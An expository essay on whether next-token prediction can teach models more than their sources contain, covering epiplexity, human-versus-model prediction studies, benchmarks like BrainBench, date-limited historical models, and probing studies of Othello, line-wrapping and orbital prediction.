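Here $X$ is the dataset, $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit, and $|P|$ is the length of a program in bits. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the best program, and the time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that remain unpredictable:

$$S_T(X)=|P^{*}|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\right]$$

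Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short program computes a million bits from a random starting point, and that there are three ways to describe the result:

| Program | Length | Bits left unpredictable | Total | Within the time limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Yes |
| Use a large collection of learned regularities | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | Yes |
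| Recompute the data exactly | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | No |

For a learner with the time limit, the best program is the collection of regularities, and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. Without the limit, the exact program is best, and the epiplexity falls to 300 bits. The learner with less computation therefore has more to learn about the same data.

Data has high epiplexity only if a limited learner can partly understand it. Random bits have almost none, because no program predicts them better than a tiny one that treats them as coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. Similarly, a list of products of enormous primes wouldn't teach a limited learner to factor, because the primes are noise to a learner that can't make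 progress on factoring.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how much worse the network did on each new batch of training data than the finished network would do:

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is a batch and $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that batch. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small if the loss never falls, as with noise, and also if it falls at once, as with a trivial pattern. It is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

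Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is a heuristic. A stricter method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that text. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, though the two methods usually rank datasets similarly. The simpler method is therefore better for comparing datasets than for measuring how many bits a network has learned.

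### Working out what the writer left out

Several of their experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that change step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's new value from the old values of that cell and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule takes eight bits to write down, and there are 256 rules. Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's old value if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and the opposite of that value otherwise. The rule is simple to apply, but its results look random and are hard to trace back to earlier rows.

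For each training example, a program drew 32 random bits and applied Rule 30 four times. The network received the starting row without its first $h$ bits and had to predict the final row. The program started with all 32 bits and only had to apply the rule, but the network had to work out the missing bits from the part of the final row it had already read.

With five bits missing, there are 32 possible starting rows. A predictor could run all 32 through the rule and, as each cell of the final row appears, discard the candidates whose results disagree with it. Once a single candidate is left, the rest of the row is certain, so the predictor loses only five bits. A predictor that treated every cell affected by a missing bit as a coin toss could lose as many as 13 bits, because in four steps a bit can affect cells up to four places away on either side.

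Finzi and colleagues tried every $h$ from 0 to 5, and each time the loss settled at $h$ bits, as it would for a predictor that had worked out the missing bits as well as possible. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$, and the measured epiplexity rose too. They note that this is consistent with the network testing all the candidates, though loss curves alone can't establish that it did.

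The networks had three layers and were the same size for every $h$, so each prediction took about the same amount of computation. The amount of training, however, grew exponentially with $h$. With at most 32 candidates, a small network could apparently do the whole inference in one forward pass once it had learned how. Each further missing bit would double the number of candidates, and eventually there would be too many for a network of that size to test.

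In the other experiment of this kind, the inverse is much easier to find. A program drew a random table for a Markov chain with eight symbols, giving the probability that each symbol would follow each of the others. It then used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The network's input was the table, with the entries for $h$ of the symbols removed, followed by the sequence.

Where the network had the table's entries, it could look up the probabilities. For the missing ones, it had to count what had happened so far. If a symbol had appeared 20 times and B had followed it 12 times, B should get a probability of roughly 60% the next time that symbol appeared. When only some entries were missing, the network first learned to use the table and later learned to count, and its final loss matched the best achievable by combining the two. Epiplexity was higher in these mixed cases than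 when the table was complete or entirely missing, because either of those cases required only one of the two skills.

The program that wrote the sequences never counted anything, so a network can acquire a method that its source didn't use. But the source didn't need to count because it had the whole table, and it would have predicted the sequence better than the network did. The network's extra inference makes up for information that the source had and the network lacks. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, similarly says that if a learner receives the simulator's code along with the simulated price data, there may be almost no structure left to discover.

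This limits what one can conclude about people. A network that reads a person's essay lacks the writer's memories and intentions, so it may need elaborate inference to estimate what the writer simply knew. That inference could take more computation than the writer used while writing, and the network could still predict what comes next less accurately than the writer could.

### A longer program with fewer steps

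Rule 54 shows how a learner can end up knowing more than its source for a different reason. Finzi and colleagues first compared three rules on rows of 64 cells and had networks predict the result of 48 steps with nothing hidden. The networks learned Rule 15, which produces a regular pattern, almost immediately, but made no progress on Rule 30. On Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly and the measured epiplexity was high.

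Rules like 54 produce small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide. Some of these patterns are called gliders in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional relative. Someone without time to apply the rule at every step does better to learn which gliders exist, how fast they move and what happens when two meet. This takes much longer to write down than the eight-bit rule, but it gives a quick approximate answer.

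Another experiment compared both strategies on Rule 54 over 64 steps. One group of networks predicted the final row directly. The other wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all, including the last. At small computing budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity fell sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned to apply the rule itself, while the direct predictors relied on gliders and collisions, but they didn't report finding gliders inside a network. Writing out only two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, probably because each jump was still too long.

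The source applied its rule 64 times in sequence, but the networks had at most 32 layers, so none of them could complete all 64 applications at one per layer. They needed a longer program because they couldn't run the short one, so the predictor's extra knowledge here doesn't come from taking more steps than the source. Finzi and colleagues describe AlphaZero similarly. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. AlphaZero can't do that, and its networks hold tens of millions of weights.

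A predictor can therefore exceed its source by doing more computation, as with Rule 30, or by storing more knowledge so that it needs less computation, as with Rule 54. Finzi and colleagues claim that likelihood training can teach more than the source contains, and their claim covers both cases. Only cases like Rule 30 show that predicting a text takes more computation than writing it.

### Chess records with the ending first

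The order of a text can also change how much there is to learn from it. In ordinary information theory, two pieces of data contain the same total information whichever comes first. Finzi and colleagues prove that this is not true for a learner with limited computation, under the standard assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The researchers tested the effect on games from the chess site Lichess, using networks with 1 million to 160 million weights. Each record contained a game's moves and the final board position, with the moves first in one version of the data and the position first in the other. Working out the final position from the moves is mechanical, but predicting the moves well from the final position requires inferring how the game could have led there.

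When the board came first, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both higher, which means the networks predicted the text less well but learned more from it. The difference disappeared when the networks were given little computation, probably because they learned only surface patterns that don't depend on the order.

Finzi and colleagues then trained networks from each version on 50,000 further examples of two new tasks. The networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was significantly more accurate at judging which side stood better and by how much. They conclude that it understood positions better, but the format of the tasks might also explain the results. In the judgement task, the networks were given a board to rate, and the board-first network had always seen a board at the start. The puzzles were presented as a sequence of moves, which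 might explain why its advantage disappeared. A test in a format unfamiliar to both networks would be more convincing.

### What the theory establishes

With unlimited time, a predictor's program only has to be slightly longer than the source's. It can run the source's program on every possible hidden choice and add up the results, as in the sum for the murder mystery. The extra instructions take a fixed number of bits, however complicated the source is. But for 100 hidden bits, this method requires about $10^{30}$ runs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs per second, so no real predictor can use it.

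Finzi and colleagues think that, for predictors with realistic limits, nothing bounds how much longer the best program can be than the source's. If there were a bound, then for any generating program $G$ and some fixed constant $c$,

$$S_T(\text{output of }G)\le |G|+c$$

would hold even when the predictor had somewhat more time than $G$. They write that it "seems likely" that no such constant exists, but they don't prove it. What they do prove is that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length, and this again assumes that hard-to-reverse functions exist. The logarithm of a million is only about 20, and they call the result modest.

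Finzi and colleagues' account of emergence is also partly unproven. They call a system emergent if a slow and a fast observer need programs of about the same length to predict one step, but the slow observer needs an increasingly long program to predict many steps as the system grows. The Game of Life seems to fit this definition, since larger boards have room for more kinds of moving patterns. They say they haven't proved that it does, and they offer the Rule 54 experiment as evidence that emergent systems exist.

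Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, regardless of what that structure is useful for. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks as "largely untested". The researchers trained separate networks on five kinds of text, including GitHub code, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, and then gave them standard tests of language and reasoning. Networks trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to score better, with a correlation of 0.88, but there were only five data points and the result was only just significant at the usual level ($p=0.05$).

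Su and colleagues also used estimated epiplexity to choose training data. At 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy was 43.3% with data chosen this way, 42.8% with an existing selection method, and 42.2% with the natural mixture of text. At 124 million weights, the new method was only 0.1 percentage points ahead of the existing one. These gains suggest that epiplexity measures something useful, but not that it measures what makes a network capable.

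In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) study a formula that other researchers had proposed as a quick approximation to epiplexity. They prove that it can give identical scores to two representations of the same images, even though a simple classifier can sort the images perfectly using one and no better than chance using the other. The proof doesn't apply to epiplexity itself, but it shows how a measure of the amount of structure may not reflect whether that structure is relevant.

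### Ordinary text

All the experiments that compare a predictor with its source use sources that researchers wrote, so the researchers can say that a source never counted symbols, or that its rule takes eight bits. Nobody knows how long a program that simulates a person and the events they write about would be, or how much computation it would use.

Finzi and colleagues still estimated how much structure text contains. In their measurements, web text had more epiplexity than chess records or small images, though in all three it was a tiny part of the total information. They also give a formula for epiplexity in the limit of large computing budgets, based on how the loss falls as training data increase. With their constants for language, the formula gives about 90 billion bits for a trillion tokens, or roughly 3% of the bits needed to describe the text. Since this uses the simpler method,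 the true figure may be several times smaller. Even then, the model would have learned a great deal of structure, but all of it could be things the writers knew.

The order in which people write probably makes their text easier to predict. Finzi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks reached a lower loss on English read forwards than backwards. Most arguments put the reasons before the conclusion, and most stories put causes before effects. Training should push a model most strongly to learn difficult inferences where a text reverses this order, as when a news report gives the verdict before the evidence, or a textbook prints the answer before the working.

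## Do trained models predict better than people?

Shannon's guessing game lets us compare people with language models on the task the models were trained to do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had people play a version of the game on ordinary web text and gave the same kind of text to language models. They knew of no earlier direct comparison on such text, though one study had used a podcast transcript and found that GPT-2 guessed correctly 36% of the time, compared with 28% for a group of 50 people.

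Some people had claimed that humans were better at predicting text. A 2020 presentation gave an estimated human perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a perplexity of 12 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely words. The human figure was extrapolated rather than measured. It came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of a few weak models and extended it far beyond the best of them.

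### Two guessing games

In the first experiment, 60 people visited a website that showed them random passages from a collection of web pages. Some were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the study, and others came from a Facebook group. They earned $30 an hour. Participants guessed each token, then saw the correct one before guessing the next.

The players made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56%, and GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with only 125 million weights, beat every player. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%.

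Counting correct guesses ignores most of what the loss measures, so the second experiment measured the probabilities people assign. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. Each of 54 players saw the opening of a web page and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights. The player rated their confidence that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from eleven levels that ranged from 1% to 99%.

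If $h(x)$ is the probability that a person gives to token $x$, and $y$ is the real token, then

$$\frac{1}{h(y)}=\sum_x\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}$$

because the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there were only three tokens, and a player thought the two wrong ones were half and a quarter as likely as the real one. The ratios add up to 1.75, so the player gives the real token a probability of 57%. With a full vocabulary the researchers couldn't collect every ratio. They used the ratios for tokens that GPT-2 small happened to produce, and gave extra weight to those it seldom produces. They also pooled the answers of different players, which assumes that everyone has the same probabilities.

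Players knew that one candidate came from a language model, so anyone who thought the model imitated web text perfectly would have to answer 50% every time. To avoid this, the researchers designed a scoring rule that made it best to ignore where the candidates came from, but some players found the rule hard to understand.

After 1,640 comparisons, the players' estimated loss was again higher than that of small models. Shlegeris and colleagues published a revised version of the study in a machine learning journal in 2024. They still concluded that people are consistently worse at next-token prediction than models such as GPT-2-large, which appeared in 2019.

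### How far the comparison is fair

The players had little training. People who call a Go program superhuman are comparing it with champions who studied the game for years, and nobody has practiced guessing tokens that much. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but think it very unlikely that even the best could beat much larger models. The results of the seven most persistent players give this slight support, since they did no better than average after five hours of guessing.

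Token boundaries also put people at a disadvantage. A player who guesses the right word can still lose the point if the tokenizer splits that word into fragments. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing fragments, because the filter also removes many rare names. Models may have an advantage on those names because they have seen how often each one occurs.

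The confidence scale could also have raised the players' loss. Its lowest setting was 1%, so players could not mark a word as a one-in-a-million candidate. If someone gave 1% to each of 50,000 wrong tokens, the ratios would add up to about 505, and the real token would get a probability of 0.2%. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers rounded the models' answers to the same eleven levels. They acknowledge that part of the players' high loss probably reflects trouble with stating probabilities rather than with predicting text.

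These objections make it unclear exactly which small model predicts as well as a person, but they hardly affect the comparison with GPT-3, let alone with the far larger models of 2026.

GPT-2 can predict text better than people, even though people write much more coherently, because a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible continuations, while a writer needs only one good one. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that some of a network's capacity therefore goes to features that readers don't notice when they judge whether a text makes sense. Predicting web pages also requires a huge range of facts, perhaps more than a person can remember.

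In the online debate about the result, one critic argued that writing was the fairer test, because people write whole articles that fit in among other human articles and the models of 2022 did not. Another participant replied that no system could surpass a group at producing what that group produces, because the group is by definition the best possible performer. A model can predict human text better than people can, but it can at most match them at producing typical human text.

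Models trained on human writing became better than people at predicting the next token years ago, while they still wrote poorly and reasoned even worse. Human skill at prediction is therefore not a ceiling for models, but a superhuman score on the training task is no evidence of superhuman ability at anything else. Much of the lead could come from better predicting how often a surname occurs or which phrase a sports reporter will use next.

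### Choosing the real result of an experiment

A more demanding test uses text whose content nobody knew when the model was trained. Yudkowsky's example was the results section of a paper. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a test called BrainBench, which uses 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023. Neuroscientists changed the outcome in each abstract, for instance by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions, but kept the background and methods the same. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

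A program computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice. BrainBench therefore measures each model's predictions directly, without having it generate an answer.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. Assuming that every question was either answered correctly without guessing or guessed at random, the models answered about 63% without guessing and the experts about 27%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item raised the human average to just 66.2%. Base models did better than the chat versions made from them, so the models' advantage did not come from post-training.

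The models relied on the surrounding context as well as the altered sentences. Their scores fell sharply when they saw only the altered sentences, and also fell when sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield replaced part of the context. Models and people found different items hard. The correlation in item difficulty was 0.15 between a typical model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

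Choosing between two finished abstracts is easier than forecasting an experiment's result from its design. Scientists write an abstract after they have the result, so the way they introduce the question may hint at the answer. The experts saw the same hints, but a model that is better at predicting how scientists write may also be better at using those hints.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. They compared each model's perplexity with how far zlib, a common compression program, could shrink the same text. If zlib compresses a passage poorly but the model predicts it very well, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but BrainBench did not. This check isn't sensitive enough to rule out memorisation, because for models with known training data it gave similar results for scientific articles inside and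 outside the training set. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though early papers are more likely to have had a preprint in the training data, and this is stronger evidence against memorisation.

The strongest evidence comes from networks whose whole training set is known. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained three networks of the GPT-2 design from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers published between 2002 and 2022. The smallest, with 124 million weights, matched the experts on BrainBench, and the largest, with 774 million, surpassed them. The networks had no post-training, so next-token prediction was enough for a very small network to beat specialists at recognising the outcomes of studies published after the training text ended.

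Luo, Ramscar and Love also trained networks on the same papers with every character in reverse order. These networks had higher perplexity but did at least as well on BrainBench. The forward and reversed networks used different tokens, so their perplexities aren't exactly comparable. Still, a network can apparently be worse at predicting the text as a whole but no worse at telling a real finding from a false one, because perplexity also depends on predicting much that has no bearing on neuroscience.

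The models probably succeed because each finding is related to many earlier ones, which are scattered over more papers than anyone can read, much like the bat farmers' records. The models are more capable than individual experts at this one task, but that doesn't show they could explain the findings or design the experiments.

People and models fail on different items, so combining their judgments can improve results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues report that the combination does better on BrainBench than either alone. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations on 100 further items written by GPT-4, where the models' lead over people was smaller.

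### Harder predictions in science

The models' advantage is much less clear in *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments across the natural sciences. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Some frontier models beat the experts, but none was nearly accurate enough for a laboratory to rely on.

In SciPredict, the experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. The experts' predictions were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome could not be predicted without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it could. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated the outcome. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the two perplexities were further apart. One possible reason is that BrainBench takes confidence from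 the probabilities a model assigns to the text, which can carry information that its stated judgments miss. A simpler possibility is that SciPredict's questions are harder. Either way, the experts would be more useful to a laboratory deciding which experiments it can skip.

Some AI research outcomes are definite, such as which of two methods scores higher, and anyone can check them by running both. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) collected 1,585 such comparisons. Its human baseline was more generous than BrainBench's because groups of five experts together spent over 45 minutes on each prediction. The paper also included new, unpublished projects, whose results could not have been in the training text.

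All of these tests are about experiments, which researchers choose partly because existing knowledge is relevant to them. Wars, elections and inventions depend on many things that nobody wrote down. If a forecasting system can also search the news, it is even harder to tell how much of its ability came from next-token prediction and how much came from post-training.

### Models that stop at a date

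Researchers can run a cleaner test by training a model only on text from before a certain date and then asking it about what happened next. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1913 isn't enough because, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, compare such a model to a historian writing about the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot unlearn the war that followed.

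A team in Zurich trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, mainly to recover how people of a period reasoned about a future they didn't know. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish text from before 1918, reports that each Ranke model has 4 billion weights and that the family learned from 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Economists have built other date-limited models for forecasting, some with a separate version for every year since 1999, so that a model can't score well on a test of predicting markets by remembering what they did.

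The largest historical model in 2026 is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model, measured in bits per byte of text. The surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

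Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did the same with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise again rose around the cut-off, but it stayed flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model whose training data presumably covered all the events.

These curves are good evidence that the models lack later knowledge, but weak evidence about foresight. A model trained on text up to 1930 might assign a low probability to a description of the first moon landing because the event was hard to foresee, or because the description uses wording that was rare at the time. The same researchers found that style affects scores when they rewrote part of a test of everyday reasoning in old-fashioned prose. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B,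 a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A fairer measure of foresight would follow BrainBench and test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real event than to a false one described in the same style.

When users ask talkie directly, it tends to give opinions typical of its time. In a conversation in The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it called a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", though it warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. Many educated people in 1930 would have said something similar. This answer fits the view that a model's text reflects the writers it imitates, but we can't tell from it whether the network could have made a better forecast. Some later text had slipped into talkie's training data, and Levine and colleagues found that the model knew some details of the Second World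 War, but its answer here didn't reflect them.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on no text about digital computers could learn to program. They gave the models a few examples in Python and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than ones trained on the web, although they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It apparently applied the idea that decoding reverses encoding, which was common before 1930, in a notation absent from its training data.

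Scientific discovery would be a much harder test. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a cut-off of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could work out quantum mechanics. But when Luo, Shinnick and colleagues gave the base version of Hla's model the harder half of a school science test, it got 24% right, about the same as guessing at random among four options. talkie got 36%, and the modern Qwen3-4B got 52%. Hla's model is too weak for testing whether text from before 1900 contains enough to derive modern physics.

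Poor data explains part of the weakness. Software had to turn page images of everything printed before 1931 into text, and it made errors. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the raw output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a modern version of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The modern version did better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap.

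### Keeping later text out

Any success by a model meant to be trained only on text from before a certain date would raise the suspicion that the answer was in its training data. Later information can get in through a modern introduction to an old book, a footnote, a library stamp or a wrong date in a catalogue. Some recent software for transcribing scanned pages is more accurate than older software, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription.

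The talkie team filtered documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later information still got through. An early version of the model could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training can also introduce modern influences. The team used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach talkie to answer questions, but later had a modern Claude model judge its replies. After this stage, an earlier version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

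For TypewriterLM, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues removed library marks and web addresses and built the list of tokens from the old text alone. In post-training, they allowed only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They then asked TypewriterLM and talkie to explain and date events from after the models' cut-offs. TypewriterLM succeeded on at most 0.1% of the events, and talkie on none.

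Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test can only detect a leak if the model can recall what it has read. Even for events before the cut-off, TypewriterLM gave a correct explanation and date only 6% of the time, and talkie 34%. In the same test, talkie gave no fully correct answers about later events, though its developers already knew of several leaks.

The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that began before 1913. The catalogue gave the year each series started, so later volumes passed the filter. The researchers expect such problems to get worse as the models grow, because a larger model needs more text, which is harder to check, and will probably memorize more of the later text that the filter misses.

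## How far training produces the inference that the objective rewards

Models beat neuroscientists at recognising the real result of an experiment, but their scores don't show how the networks do it. A network may have learned the process behind a text, or it may rely on shortcuts that work only on similar text. Kulveit expected networks with limited resources to tend towards whatever method uses the fewest. Researchers have tested what networks learn from texts whose source is completely understood, either by looking inside the trained network or by giving it a new task.

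### A board worked out from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record lists only the squares where the players moved, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal has to work out the discs' current colours.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on records of 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each square was an arbitrary token, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours. In new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a network on games from which they had removed one of the four opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. That network's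 error rate was 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the result.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. The best one, a two-layer network, got 1.7% of the squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained Othello network.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. The predicted moves shifted towards those legal on the altered board.

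Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, had error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the researchers' labelling of discs as black or white. The network stores each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so the pattern that stands for black on one turn stands for white on the next. When the labels followed this scheme, a linear probe worked, and simple vector addition was enough to change the network's predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

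This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can teach a network to infer facts that the text leaves out. But the program that generated the games also kept track of the board, so the network only matched its source. The board also affects which moves are possible at every turn, so training rewarded a better reconstruction many times in each of the 20 million games.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

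The Othello networks learned only Othello. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) looked for a comparable inference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general language model. This is the line-break study whose helical curves Scott Alexander described.

Software that wraps text at a fixed width starts a new line whenever the next word won't fit. A predictor has to infer the width from the earlier lines. In a wrapped copy of the Gettysburg Address, the first line has 34 characters, and adding the next word, "fathers", would have brought it to 42, so the width must be between 34 and 41. The second line has 40 characters, and adding the next word, "a", would have brought it to 42, so the width must be 40 or 41.

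By the third line, Claude predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width the researchers tried, from 15 to 150 characters. They didn't determine how close it came to the best possible inference about the width.

The model receives tokens as arbitrary numbers, so it has to learn how many characters each one contains. It adds up these lengths to get the position in the current line, and it builds a similar record of the line width. Attention heads then compare the two. Different heads respond to different amounts of remaining space, and together they estimate that space fairly precisely. The model compares this estimate with the length of the word it expects next. Suppose the limit is 50 characters, the line has 42 so far and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it, the word would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break.

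When the researchers removed the dimensions that hold the character count, the loss rose sharply only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the stored count with the average pattern for a different count, the model changed whether it broke the line. Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody could have discovered these curves by asking Claude in a chat.

The model can't see the page as people do, so it learned to use a list of numbers to judge how much space is left on a line. But wrapped text is common in training data, so this skill lowers the loss often and is among the easiest for training to find. Even a model with 70 million weights learns to predict line breaks.

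### Good orbits and bad forces

Sutskever described text as a shadow of the processes behind it, and the positions of planets are a shadow of gravity in the same sense. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts those positions also learns the law of gravity. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network learned by ordinary next-token prediction.

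The network predicted orbits extremely well, including those in solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that simply repeats the last position. The researchers then trained it further on a small amount of data about the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should pick this up from a few examples.

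After training on 1% of the force values for our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, the researchers trained it on force magnitudes from about 9,000 systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions on other systems. Five samples gave five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and ignored distance. When a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the program found Newton's law every time.

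Orbits don't contain all the information this test requires. A planet's acceleration is $Gm_2/r^2$, which doesn't depend on its own mass, so doubling the mass doubles the force but leaves the orbit unchanged. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by supplying two force values from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also simulated pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formulas were still wrong despite these changes.

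Vafa and colleagues also developed a general measure called an inductive bias probe. They train copies of a network on many small datasets that each follow some rule about the true state, and check whether the copies treat cases in the same state alike. In their Othello version, each dataset gave every board a random label of 0 or 1. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the retrained network should give them the same label. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello records scored 0.70, and the same design without that training scored 0.71.

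This result may be compatible with the earlier Othello work, because a researcher may be able to read the board from a network that doesn't rely on it when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues found that networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Their measure is also demanding, and prediction had still taught the transformer a good deal that carried over. In judging which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello records was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

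Newton's law of gravitation presumably appears many times in the training data of large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 points in time in each of five solar systems. They also supplied ten force values for each system, without saying that they were forces, and asked the models to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and it measured whether the models could recognise the law in a table of numbers, which is harder than stating it.

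### Kepler's description and Newton's law

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this failure to how positions are tokenized. Tokens for neighbouring bins start out unrelated, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that a linear readout of its token embeddings recovered the true coordinates only roughly ($R^2=0.86$). A network needs to represent positions accurately to work out the distance $r$.

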